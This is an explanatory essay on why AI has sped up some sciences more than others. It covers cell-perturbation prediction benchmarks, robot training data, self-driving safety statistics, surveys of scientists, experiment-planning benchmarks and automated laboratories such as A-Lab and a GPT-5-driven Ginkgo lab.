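Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which learn from broad data before being adapted to a task. One experiment used cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on data from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. Simply adding the two single-gene effects gave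 better predictions than any of the models, even though this method used no data on pairs.

The models also failed to reliably predict the effects of altering genes that were not altered in their training data. None consistently did better than simply predicting the average response to the other alterations.

A simple linear model consistently did best when it had first learned from perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. Pre-training on huge collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little. Such collections show which genes tend to be active together, but not which gene controls which. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four data sets, all from cancer cells, so the result may not hold everywhere. Even so, the result is some of the best evidence that the kind of data matters, because the biological problem stayed the same while the data changed.

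Larger data sets have since helped. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models. On one of the small data sets from the 2025 study, they too found little benefit from foundation models. On a larger one, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, some models were clearly better than others. In one cell line, the best model closed 77 percent of the gap between the accuracy of predicting the average and the highest accuracy that experimental error allows. The ten best sources of information all drew on existing knowledge, such as maps of which proteins interact and written descriptions of genes. Cole and colleagues work for GenBio AI, which develops models of this kind, but their study also reports that many of the company's own models did badly.

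Not everyone is persuaded. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out", and *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports that a much simpler method performed at least as well as deep models on four data sets.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has tried to create a version of CASP for the field. According to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted results to the first contest. Almost all the models did worse than a simple baseline at predicting the activity of each gene, and the winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics.

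The second contest was harder because teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they could see only undisturbed cells, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). The final test covered 300 genes in three such lines. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the leading teams all started from real experiments in other cells and adjusted the results. Public experiments on one common cell line already covered 277 of the 300 genes.

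The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, while the next six teams all scored between 0.31 and 0.34. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a private collection of perturbation experiments in more than 200 cell lines. Illumina sells the machines that produce such data, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. Two independent researchers came second after cleaning and combining 222 public data sets from 128 studies. Their result suggests that careful work on existing data can make up for a good deal of missing new data, though they still scored well below Illumina.

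DeepTech also reports that the best models learned what cells have in common but much less of what makes each type different. When researchers turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, while the ten best models in the validation round predicted responses with similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many changes. In the validation cells, a typical perturbation significantly affected 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted about 500.

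After the contest, Google DeepMind published CellGemma, a model trained on 564 million cell profiles. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) compared it with eight other methods in 32 settings. CellGemma recovered 49 percent of the achievable signal, while predicting the average response recovered 33 percent. Wang and colleagues also used it to search 15,000 compounds for ones that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Some worked in laboratory tests, though their effects varied between cell lines. This is real progress and useful to a laboratory that can't test 15,000 compounds, but the model still misses about half of the achievable signal.

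The number of possible experiments helps explain why AI has advanced faster with protein structures than with cells. CellGemma's data include 15,905 perturbations and 235 cell lines. A person has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so changing each one alone in all 235 lines would take 4.7 million experiments. Changing every pair would take about 200 million in each line. A protein's sequence usually leads to much the same shape wherever the protein is, so one structure can stay useful for decades, while results from one kind of cell are much less useful for predicting how another kind will respond.

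### Whether biology needs data or instruments

Ci Chu of the drug company Xaira told R&D World that the field is "data-bound or data-starved". Xaira has acted on that belief by assembling a collection of 25.6 million perturbed cells. *X-Cell*, by Wang, Karimzadeh and colleagues, describes the collection and a model, and reports results up to five times better than those of earlier models on some measures. In the 2026 contest, though, Xaira's team came third with an entry that combined the model's predictions with results from earlier experiments.

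Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, argues that more of the same data won't be enough. No existing instrument is fast, leaves the cell alive, and measures many things at once. Glowing proteins let a biologist watch a living cell second by second, but only three or four proteins at a time. Gene sequencing makes thousands of measurements, but it kills the cell, and the results arrive days later. *PerturbDiff* points out that because sequencing kills the cell, nobody can use it to measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. Researchers instead compare one group of cells with another and hope that the groups started out alike.

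Plesa's model for a better instrument is the voltage clamp, which measures the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and supplies just enough current to hold it steady. The current shows how the membrane's channels open and close. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley used such measurements to write equations that still predict nerve impulses. But the clamp controls only one of the thousands of variables that determine a cell's state. If Plesa is right, an AI company can't end the data shortage by spending more, because some of the experiments it needs are impossible.

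The argument is strongest when the goal is to steer an individual cell, and it explains less about the contest. Arc measured the true similarity of 0.55 with sequencing that destroys cells, so existing instruments can already detect the differences the models missed. Experimental data from more cell types might allow models to predict those differences without a better instrument.

### Robots

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, wrote in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He calls the shortfall in robot experience a 100,000-year data gap. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist announced GEN-0, a model trained on 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of recorded object handling. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week, and at that pace closing the gap would take nearly 1,700 years.

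An hour of reading and an hour of handling objects are hardly comparable, so the gap could be much smaller or larger in practice. Generalist found that its model got steadily better at predicting the next movement as the data grew, much as a language model's loss falls with more text. That is encouraging, but a buyer can't tell from a small average error in predicted movements how often the robot will drop a plate.

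The variety of a robot's training data may matter more than the number of hours. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks, along with data from other robots and the web. After training in about 100 different places, it did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had been trained there, though it still made many mistakes.

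Robots also lack a common data format, which may hold robotics back in addition to the shortage of recordings. One arm has six joints and another seven, and their cameras sit in different places, so a recording from one may be of limited use to the other. In 2023 a group of laboratories pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a dataset called Open X-Embodiment. A model trained on this dataset succeeded about 50 percent more often than methods the laboratories had built for their own robots, at least where each laboratory had little data.

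### Road miles and the speed limit

Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argues that a system often has to learn to handle unusual situations by doing real tasks in real organisations. Developers must wait for those situations to arise, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system is still making mistakes.

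Cotra replies that skills might transfer from fields where data is easy to collect. After ten million attempts at video games, a model might need only ten thousand real examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Cotra also suspects that unreliable models mostly lack one or two abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from few examples. A model that gained these abilities might not need to work through every rare case separately.

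Narayanan accepts that this would count against the speed limit. He would be most convinced if a model learned mostly in the laboratory to do something in the real world, such as drive, plan a wedding, or talk to a client and then draft a legal complaint. Neither of them had seen such a case by April 2025.

They pay less attention to a second reason for road miles, which is that a company has to show that the car is safe. Suppose people in ordinary cars cause r deaths per mile. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, its chance of covering m miles without a death would be e^(−rm). To bring that chance below 5 percent, the company needs

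m = ln(20)/r

The American rate is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so m is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and found that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had covered 127 million miles without a human driver. Companies can reach a conclusion sooner by counting injuries, which are far more common than deaths, but then they have to assume that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths.

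Transferring skills from games or simulators would reduce the miles a car needs for learning, but not the miles needed to prove statistically that it is safe, unless regulators and passengers came to trust a simulator instead. A statistician can't distinguish an excellent driver from a mediocre one if neither has a driving record. Drugs have a similar problem, since a good prediction that a drug is safe is not the same as a trial.

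The harm done by errors also explains some of the difference between fields. Narayanan notes that AI tools for writing research reports were more useful than agents that shop online, because a poor paragraph does less harm than a wrong purchase. A failed proof does even less, since Lean rejects it and the model tries again. Cotra replies that the first drastic effects of AI may come from people who ignore the consequences of errors. People who use AI to cause harm won't wait for evidence of safety such as 275 million miles of driving.

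### Other explanations

The six fields differ in many ways besides their data and tests, so comparing them can't by itself show which differences matter. Regulation is probably not the main one. It has slowed driverless cars, but predicting how cells in a dish will respond requires no licence, and AI is still fairly bad at it. Money doesn't explain everything either, since companies spent billions of dollars on self-driving cars for years before they could remove the safety drivers.

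The difficulty of the problems themselves is harder to rule out as an explanation. Repeating an experiment on the same kind of cell can give somewhat different results, whereas a proof is either valid or not. Cole and colleagues and the CellGemma team both account for this noise by comparing predictions with the best score that noisy measurements permit, and the models still fall short. But noise is only one kind of difficulty, and cells may also follow more complicated rules than folding proteins do.

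Good standard data may also be partly a result of having a well-defined problem. Biologists could agree on a format for protein structures because a structure is a list of atom positions. They have no equally natural way to describe a cell's state, and Plesa complains that they have settled for describing it by which genes are active because that is what their instruments measure.

Theoretical physics is a partial counterexample to the view that scarce data holds back AI progress. Chandra and colleagues report in *TheoPhysEval* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model, gave the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations. It did so without an equivalent of the Protein Data Bank for physics calculations. The model's attempts cost less than $3 each on average, while a typical calculation would take a leading expert up to a day. The model also found errors in some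 of the human solutions.

It did have help from neighbouring fields. Physicists have published many worked calculations, and much of the skill required is mathematical, which models can practise with reliable checks. Cotra could fairly cite this as an example of transfer. But every problem was well defined and had a definite answer, so the problems didn't test whether a model could decide what to calculate. They also required no new measurements, which Amodei thinks particle physics lacks.

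A cleaner test would vary the amount of data within a single field. Researchers could train the same cell model on a tenth, a third and all of one dataset, then measure its errors on a cell line excluded from training. Xaira's X-Cell paper reports that prediction improves along a power law, with an exponent similar to those of language models. If, for example, errors fell with the amount of data to the power of 0.1, going from Xaira's 25.6 million cells to a billion would reduce errors by about 30 percent, and halving them would take about 26 billion cells.

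## What scientists report and how AI does at planning experiments

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked scientists directly what holds up their work from week to week, which comparisons between fields don't show. Their report, *AI in Science: Early Insights*, is a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, analysed 15 million conversations with Google's AI model Gemini, and compiled a list of 2,690 specialised AI models for science.

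### Where researchers say they are stuck

About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

In the survey, 24 percent of respondents named physical experiments and data collection as the biggest limit on their research, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). No other answer was more common. The share rose to 30 percent in the physical sciences and engineering, but most respondents in those fields still named something else.

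Laboratory work can also become the main bottleneck without getting any slower. Suppose a project used to need ten weeks of analysis and eight weeks in the laboratory, and AI cuts the analysis to two weeks. The laboratory work is now the main constraint, but it still takes eight weeks, and the project finishes eight weeks sooner. Some of the 44 percent may be describing this kind of success. More than 80 percent of the respondents said their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years.

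About three-quarters said AI saved them time, and the average saving was 6.9 hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let a researcher do the same work about 1.2 times as fast, which is useful but far below the tenfold acceleration that Jones counts as transformative. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. A researcher who saved 6.9 hours and spent a quarter of that on checking would still save about five hours a week.

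In biology, checking an AI prediction can mean running an experiment. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, points out that in such fields the time spent checking and the downstream bottleneck are the same thing. The survey's two findings therefore overlap, and adding them would count some laboratory work twice.

Scientists put about a fifth of the time AI saved them into experiments and data collection. That is roughly 1.4 hours a week. Researchers in many fields already spent nearly 8 hours a week on this work, so AI may have increased their experimental work by about 17 percent just by freeing them from other tasks. But working hours are a poor measure of how slow an experiment is. A cell culture that grows over a weekend takes none of the researcher's time but still delays the result by two days.

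### How far to trust the answers

The scientists came from online panels, and Hall warns that frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Ten months earlier, the publisher Elsevier had surveyed 3,000 researchers, as described in *Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025). Knowledgespeak reports that 54 percent of the American respondents and 57 percent of the British ones thought AI could save time, well below the three-quarters in Google's panel. Only 30 percent of the Americans said it accelerated discovery. The gap between the surveys is consistent with Hall's warning, but it doesn't prove that the panel was biased, because the questions differed and AI improved between the two surveys.

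Respondents also had to remember how things stood two or three years earlier. Nobody counted their hypotheses, and a laboratory's backlog would also grow if it lost a grant or a technician. Nobody measured discoveries either, so a scientist who publishes more papers may report higher output without having found anything more important.

Google also has an interest in the results, because it sells AI and large time savings are good publicity. The bottleneck finding suits Google too, since it gives a reason other than the AI's own limits for why better AI hasn't yet produced a wave of new medicines. Some other findings are less flattering. Nearly half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, with plenty of data and clear ways to judge success, while fewer than 30 percent said it made them more willing to take on risky ones. If AI does affect their choices this way,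 it will draw researchers away from the questions where data are scarcest.

The Gemini conversations don't depend on memory, but they show only what people do with a chatbot. About 360,000 of the 15 million seemed to involve real research, and quantitative analysis and modelling made up 42 percent of those. OpenAI's similar study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), covered 1,819 academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. It found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The two companies may have sorted messages differently, but both found scientists using chatbots mainly for desk work. In OpenAI's survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is not very surprising because they had chosen to sign up for the plan.

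The list of specialised models covers all 26 broad fields in OpenAlex, a database of academic work, and 83 percent of the narrower ones. Most subjects therefore have at least one model, but coverage doesn't measure how well the models work. A cell model that predicts no better than a simple average would count as much as AlphaFold.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten researchers and engineers at the company, explains why a backlog of untested ideas might grow. The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances when people propose ideas and then try to refute them. AI agents, which can use software tools and work through many steps towards a goal, have made it easy to propose ideas, but refuting them still takes equipment, materials and time. For example, an agent can suggest a gene that might reverse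 ageing in cells, but somebody has to alter the gene and wait for the cells to grow.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies Amdahl's law to a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of the time. Speeding up those steps could save at most that 5 percent, so one could conclude that coming up with ideas faster hardly matters.

But if a better idea halved the experimental work in Blekhman's example, the project would go about 1.9 times as fast, even if the thinking took as long as before. So it matters more whether AI can identify which experiments scientists can skip.

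### Two successes for Co-Scientist

Google DeepMind gives two examples of this from Co-Scientist, a system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The first concerns José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of antibiotic-resistant bacteria spreads resistance. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top one matched the team's unpublished finding that pieces of DNA carrying resistance acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new species of bacteria.

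This is impressive, but part of the answer was already in print. Penadés's team had published a paper in 2023 about how these pieces of DNA steal virus tails. The team had also already done the experiments that showed Co-Scientist's top explanation was right. Having the idea in the first week might have spared the team years of wrong turns, but they would still have had to test it. Google DeepMind doesn't say how much of the decade was spent looking for the idea and how much was spent testing it.

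The second case is a better test because nobody knew the answer in advance. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Peltz chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and encouraged liver cells to regenerate.

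With only five drugs, luck could easily explain the difference. If two of the five worked and the drugs had been divided at random, three to Co-Scientist and two to Peltz, Co-Scientist would have gotten both working drugs 30 percent of the time. A drug that works on cells may still fail in patients.

Google chose both stories, and companies are more likely to publicise successes than suggestions that wasted months of work. The stories show that an AI system can sometimes rank a good idea first, but finding out how often that happens would require counting the failures too.

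### Choosing the next experiment

Benchmarks count failures as well as successes. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built the 20 tasks in *LabBench* from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an AI agent gets the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and must decide what to do next. Graders score its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

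Five agents tried each task once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent, while the other three met between 18 and 30 percent. The agents were better at understanding old experiments than at choosing new ones. On average, they met 47 percent of the criteria that required them to say what something was, but only 21 percent of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

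In one task, the records covered four treatments that kill cells. One of them set off an especially strong early response from NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes when a cell is under stress. The response might have caused the cells to die or just coincided with their death. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out which, but ranked it second.

Reilly and colleagues then added a sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to give the top rank to the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. Its score on the task rose from 4 of 20 criteria to 15. They gave similar hints on four other tasks where every agent had got the main decision wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got the main decision right on all five tasks. Its average score on those tasks rose from 33 to 64 percent.

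Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the biological knowledge but don't reliably use it. That seems right but incomplete, because whoever wrote the hints knew which evidence mattered, and spotting that evidence is much of a scientist's job. A laboratory could add the advice about causes and bystanders to every request, but the hint to judge measurements of DNA fragments by the whole range of sizes is useful only to someone who already suspects that the agent is looking at the wrong feature.

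A score of 41 percent doesn't mean that AI chooses the right experiment 41 percent of the time, because Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that an AI solved too easily, which lowers the scores by design. The criteria also treat the laboratory's decision as correct, although another experiment might have been just as good. The study compares only AI agents, so the results don't show how often a second biologist would have agreed with the first. It also has only twenty tasks. The researchers' company, Gamow Labs, offers to produce more tasks for customers, so it benefits if AI looks weak at something its data might fix.

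*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026), from a university team, is a larger test of a narrower skill. It turns published experiments into six research campaigns. An agent orders a batch of experiments and uses the results to choose the next batch. To pass, it must find enough good designs within its budget and deliver a model that ranks unseen designs well. The table covers the five campaigns where the first requirement is to find a certain number of good designs. The figures for random choice are calculated from the share of good designs in each campaign.

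| Campaign | Experiments allowed | Designs to choose from | Good designs expected at random | Good designs needed | Passes in 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-cutting enzymes | 384 | 20,000 | 76 | 190 | 8 |
| Biosensors | 30 | 677 | 2.6 | 21 | 7 |
| Catalysts for making propylene | 60 | 736 | 1.1 | 7 | 6 |
| Conditions for a drug-making reaction | 192 | 2,764 | 12 | 32 | 12 |
| Catalysts for producing oxygen | 192 | 3,419 | 16 | 55 | 13 |

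The sixth campaign, on magnetic alloys, was the hardest and had five passes. Across all six campaigns, ten combinations of model and software together passed 51 of 180 trials. GPT-6 Astra passed 72 percent of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67 percent, while several smaller models passed hardly any.

A laboratory choosing at random would need about 526 experiments to find 32 good conditions for the drug-making reaction, so an agent that found them in 192 saved almost two-thirds of the work. Many of the agents that failed also chose well. By the second round, agents in failed trials were picking good designs 2.0 to 7.6 times as often as random choice would.

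Real laboratories don't choose at random, however. For each campaign, Wen and Liu also wrote an ordinary program that a scientist might use, such as one that samples widely at first and then concentrates on the most promising designs. These programs passed all six campaigns, but Wen and Liu had set the pass marks to make sure they would, so the result can't show that the programs are better than the best agents. It does suggest that laboratories could get much of the saving without a leading AI model.

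The agents may also have seen some of the published results in training. They chose from a fixed list of designs, with a clear measure of success, whereas the LabBench agents had to work out what kind of experiment would answer the question. This probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. AI can already reduce the number of experiments needed when scientists have decided what to vary and measure, but it is much less reliable at making those decisions.

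### What is in the backlog

A growing list of untested hypotheses might contain many discoveries that only need laboratory time, or it might be mostly junk. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month. It used to come up with ten a month itself, and one in twenty was right, so it made a discovery every two months on average. It now gets a hundred ideas a month from AI instead. The table shows how many discoveries it can expect each month.

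| Ideas each month | Share that are right | Chosen at random | Chosen three times better than chance | Chosen perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

With AI, the laboratory's backlog grows by 90 ideas a month whether 5 percent or only 1 percent of them are right. If 5 percent are right and the laboratory selects ideas three times better than chance, it makes three times as many discoveries as before. If only 1 percent are right, it makes fewer discoveries than it did without AI.

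There is little evidence about which case is more realistic. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers. Automated judges, including leading AI models, agreed only weakly with the scientists, which is a bad sign for any laboratory that hopes to use AI to sort its backlog. But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and Peltz's expert choices were the ones that failed, so the scientists' ratings aren't a reliable measure of truth either.

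For now, the growing backlog of untested hypotheses is better evidence that they have become easy to generate than that a shortage of experiments is holding back discoveries. Experiments are slow, and extra laboratory capacity would be very valuable if many of the waiting ideas are right, but if most are wrong, doubling the number of tests would mainly produce more negative results.

A laboratory could find out whether AI has changed the success rate of its ideas by testing a random sample of those still waiting and comparing the results with those from before it used AI. Google DeepMind is already paying independent scientists to test hypotheses that AI agents helped produce. If the scientists publish every result, including the failures, outsiders could make a first estimate of how many of these hypotheses are right.

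## How far physical experiments can be sped up

Robots could provide some of the extra laboratory capacity. In an automated laboratory, robots carry out the experiments, and an AI system often chooses which ones to run. Governments have begun to pay for such laboratories. Google DeepMind mentions $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a national network, and the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory in Britain.

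### One round in a robot laboratory

In one of the best-documented projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory in Boston that belongs to the company Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe the work. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid extracted from broken-up cells, so nobody has to keep the cells alive. Each round had six steps:

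1. GPT-5 proposed recipes, each a list of ingredients and amounts. One plastic plate with 384 tiny wells held 78 recipes, with four copies of each, plus controls.
2. Ordinary software rejected any design that used unavailable ingredients or volumes the robots couldn't dispense.
3. More software translated the design into robot instructions, and the robots mixed the ingredients.
4. The plates sat in an incubator, usually for 20 hours.
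5. An instrument measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contains more of it.
6. GPT-5 read the results, wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next batch.

Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates and tested nearly 30,000 recipes. The cheapest recipe produced a gram of protein for $422, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and made 27 percent more protein per litre. Only two plates had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 made a mistake converting nanolitres to microlitres, so every well contained only two kinds of sugar.

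How much of the saving is due to GPT-5 is unclear. The figures imply that the mixture became about $390 per litre cheaper, and that roughly four-fifths of this came from using less cell extract and less DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. But the standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, and Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols. The case for crediting GPT-5 with the higher yield is stronger, but the staff improved the extract and the DNA after the third round, just before the results jumped. At that point GPT-5 also got internet access and the paper describing the record recipe. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary optimisation program on the same equipment.

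The choice of protein also made the task easier. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that good experimental designs are hard to produce and verify. Using a protein that glows removes much of the difficulty of verification. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their recipes on twelve other proteins, only six were produced in amounts visible in a standard test.

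### Seventeen days of experiments and two years of argument

Robots can also produce results faster than people can interpret them properly. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes and heats powders to make inorganic materials. According to Chemistry World, its developers reported in 2023 that it had run 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. It ran about nine experiments for each success, which would be extraordinary for a human chemist.

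A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays gives clues to how the atoms are arranged. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the patterns by hand and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought about two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms are scattered at random over the same sites. A computer prediction that gives each kind of atom its own fixed sites looks like a different compound, but the furnace may produce the known disordered crystal. Leeman and colleagues also criticized the A-Lab team for looking for evidence of the new compound without properly testing whether known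 ones explained the pattern equally well.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, who developed A-Lab, published *Author Correction* in January 2026. They say they checked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 identifications, with the other four inconclusive. They also say "new" had meant new to their prediction system, not necessarily new to science. The two groups still disagree about how many products the system identified correctly, but the developers no longer claim dozens of discoveries. It took more than two years to establish what 17 days of experiments had shown.

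A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports that its developers have written new analysis software that refers ambiguous patterns to an expert. At A-Lab's speed, if the software referred just 5 percent of patterns, the expert would have to judge ambiguous ones as fast as five human researchers produce patterns of any kind.

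Google's robots have run into a similar problem. The Chinese news report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (科学网, 2026) describes a search for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a muscle protein. Google's AI system seemed to have found a better molecule, until a control experiment showed that the molecule didn't recognise the protein. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. A false lead that wastes one round is much less harmful than one that is published in a journal, so it probably makes sense to use some of the extra capacity for controls.

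### Whether the AI learns from the results

Many automated laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the result of each possible experiment and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The laboratory's software then picks an experiment that looks promising or that would remove a lot of uncertainty. Language models can also choose experiments, using chemistry learned in training, but they may rely on it too much.

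*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a contest to find a better catalyst with 160 experiments. The human team spent 34.7 hours thinking, while the AI needed about one hour and ran experiments twice as fast. But the experts tried a wider variety of mixtures, and their catalyst was more active on average than those from two AI runs. The AI also made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The paper also cites a study in which Gupta and colleagues secretly shuffled the measurements before showing them to AI agents. The agents did about as well as before, which suggests they chose experiments from prior knowledge and hardly learned from the results. Adding a statistical selection step restored the missing performance.

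Möller and colleagues' system uses a language model to set up the problem and respond to unexpected events, and Bayesian optimisation to make the repetitive choices. In a five-day chemistry campaign, it raised the yield of a reaction from 30 to 59 percent in 23 experiments. It cost less than a campaign directed by people and used much less starting material, even though running the language model was expensive. In another campaign, the system detected and corrected a measurement failure halfway through. It missed its target but correctly concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach it, which is useful for researchers to know. An ordinary optimiser would have continued running experiments.

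### Where people still step in

Other recent projects range from very simple tasks to quite demanding ones. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a robot that mixes dyes to match a target colour. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes AI agents that plan and run physics experiments, using several different language models in separate roles.

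| Laboratory | Reported work | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Dye mixing | 288 mixtures in a little over 24 hours | Nothing during the runs |
| Möller and colleagues' chemistry campaign | 23 experiments in five days | Confirmed that the right vials were in place |
| Quantum spins | An investigation of defects in a solid | Built the apparatus and set limits on voltage and power |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | 480 plates in six months | Wrote robot protocols, prepared and loaded ingredients, improved the materials |
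| Google's biology laboratory | Repeated rounds of molecule design | Reviewed designs, checked protocols and supervised robots |
| A-Lab | Powder synthesis around the clock | Fixed jams and spills, set the direction of research |

The simplest task needed the least human work. At A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop everything until a graduate student logs in remotely and tries to fix it. Nobody has published a good count of such interruptions per thousand experiments, which would be more informative than calling a lab "autonomous".

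AI could soon do some of this work too. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), GPT-6 Astra built virtual copies of laboratory equipment and wrote workflows for the real machines. But a mistake can break an instrument or waste a scarce sample, so developers have reasons to keep people involved. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) let an agent choose and interpret measurements within limits set by people, but required authorisation for anything that would change the state of the laboratory.

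Wages make up less of the cost of an experiment once robots do most of the work. Smith and colleagues say that ingredients and disposable supplies account for most of the cost of experiments in such laboratories, though they don't give a total for their project. If they are right, running ten times as many experiments will cost nearly ten times as much, however cheap AI becomes. After automating, a laboratory that was short of staff may instead be limited by its budget for plates and chemicals.

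### More tests or faster tests

Robots mostly increase the number of tests a laboratory can finish in a given time (throughput), rather than reduce the wait for the result of each test (delay). This can still shorten a project, because a laboratory that runs more tests at once may need fewer rounds of testing.

Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses of a drug that kills a certain kind of cell, and each test takes a week. With one test a week, the best plan is to try the middle dose and then keep halving the remaining range. With nine tests a week, the biologist can divide the range into ten parts instead.

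| Tests at once | Weeks needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Doing about a hundred times as many tests makes the project ten times as fast. After that, more robots don't help, because the cells still take a week to respond. The example also assumes a favorable case, in which the biologist knows in advance which doses to try. If the first round shows that an unexpected gene is responsible, the biologist has to make cells without that gene before running the next test, and couldn't have included them in the first round.

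Ginkgo's project was far from this kind of limit. Its six 20-hour incubations took up five of about 180 days. The rest of the time went on running hundreds of plates, buying ingredients that GPT-5 had specified, improving materials and analysing results. If each round had taken two days, the project would have taken 12 days, or one-fifteenth of the time. Incubation would then account for over 40 percent of the schedule, and further automation would save much less time. So automated laboratories may have a lot of room to speed up before biological processes limit them, even if their current results are modest.

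### Which delays can be avoided

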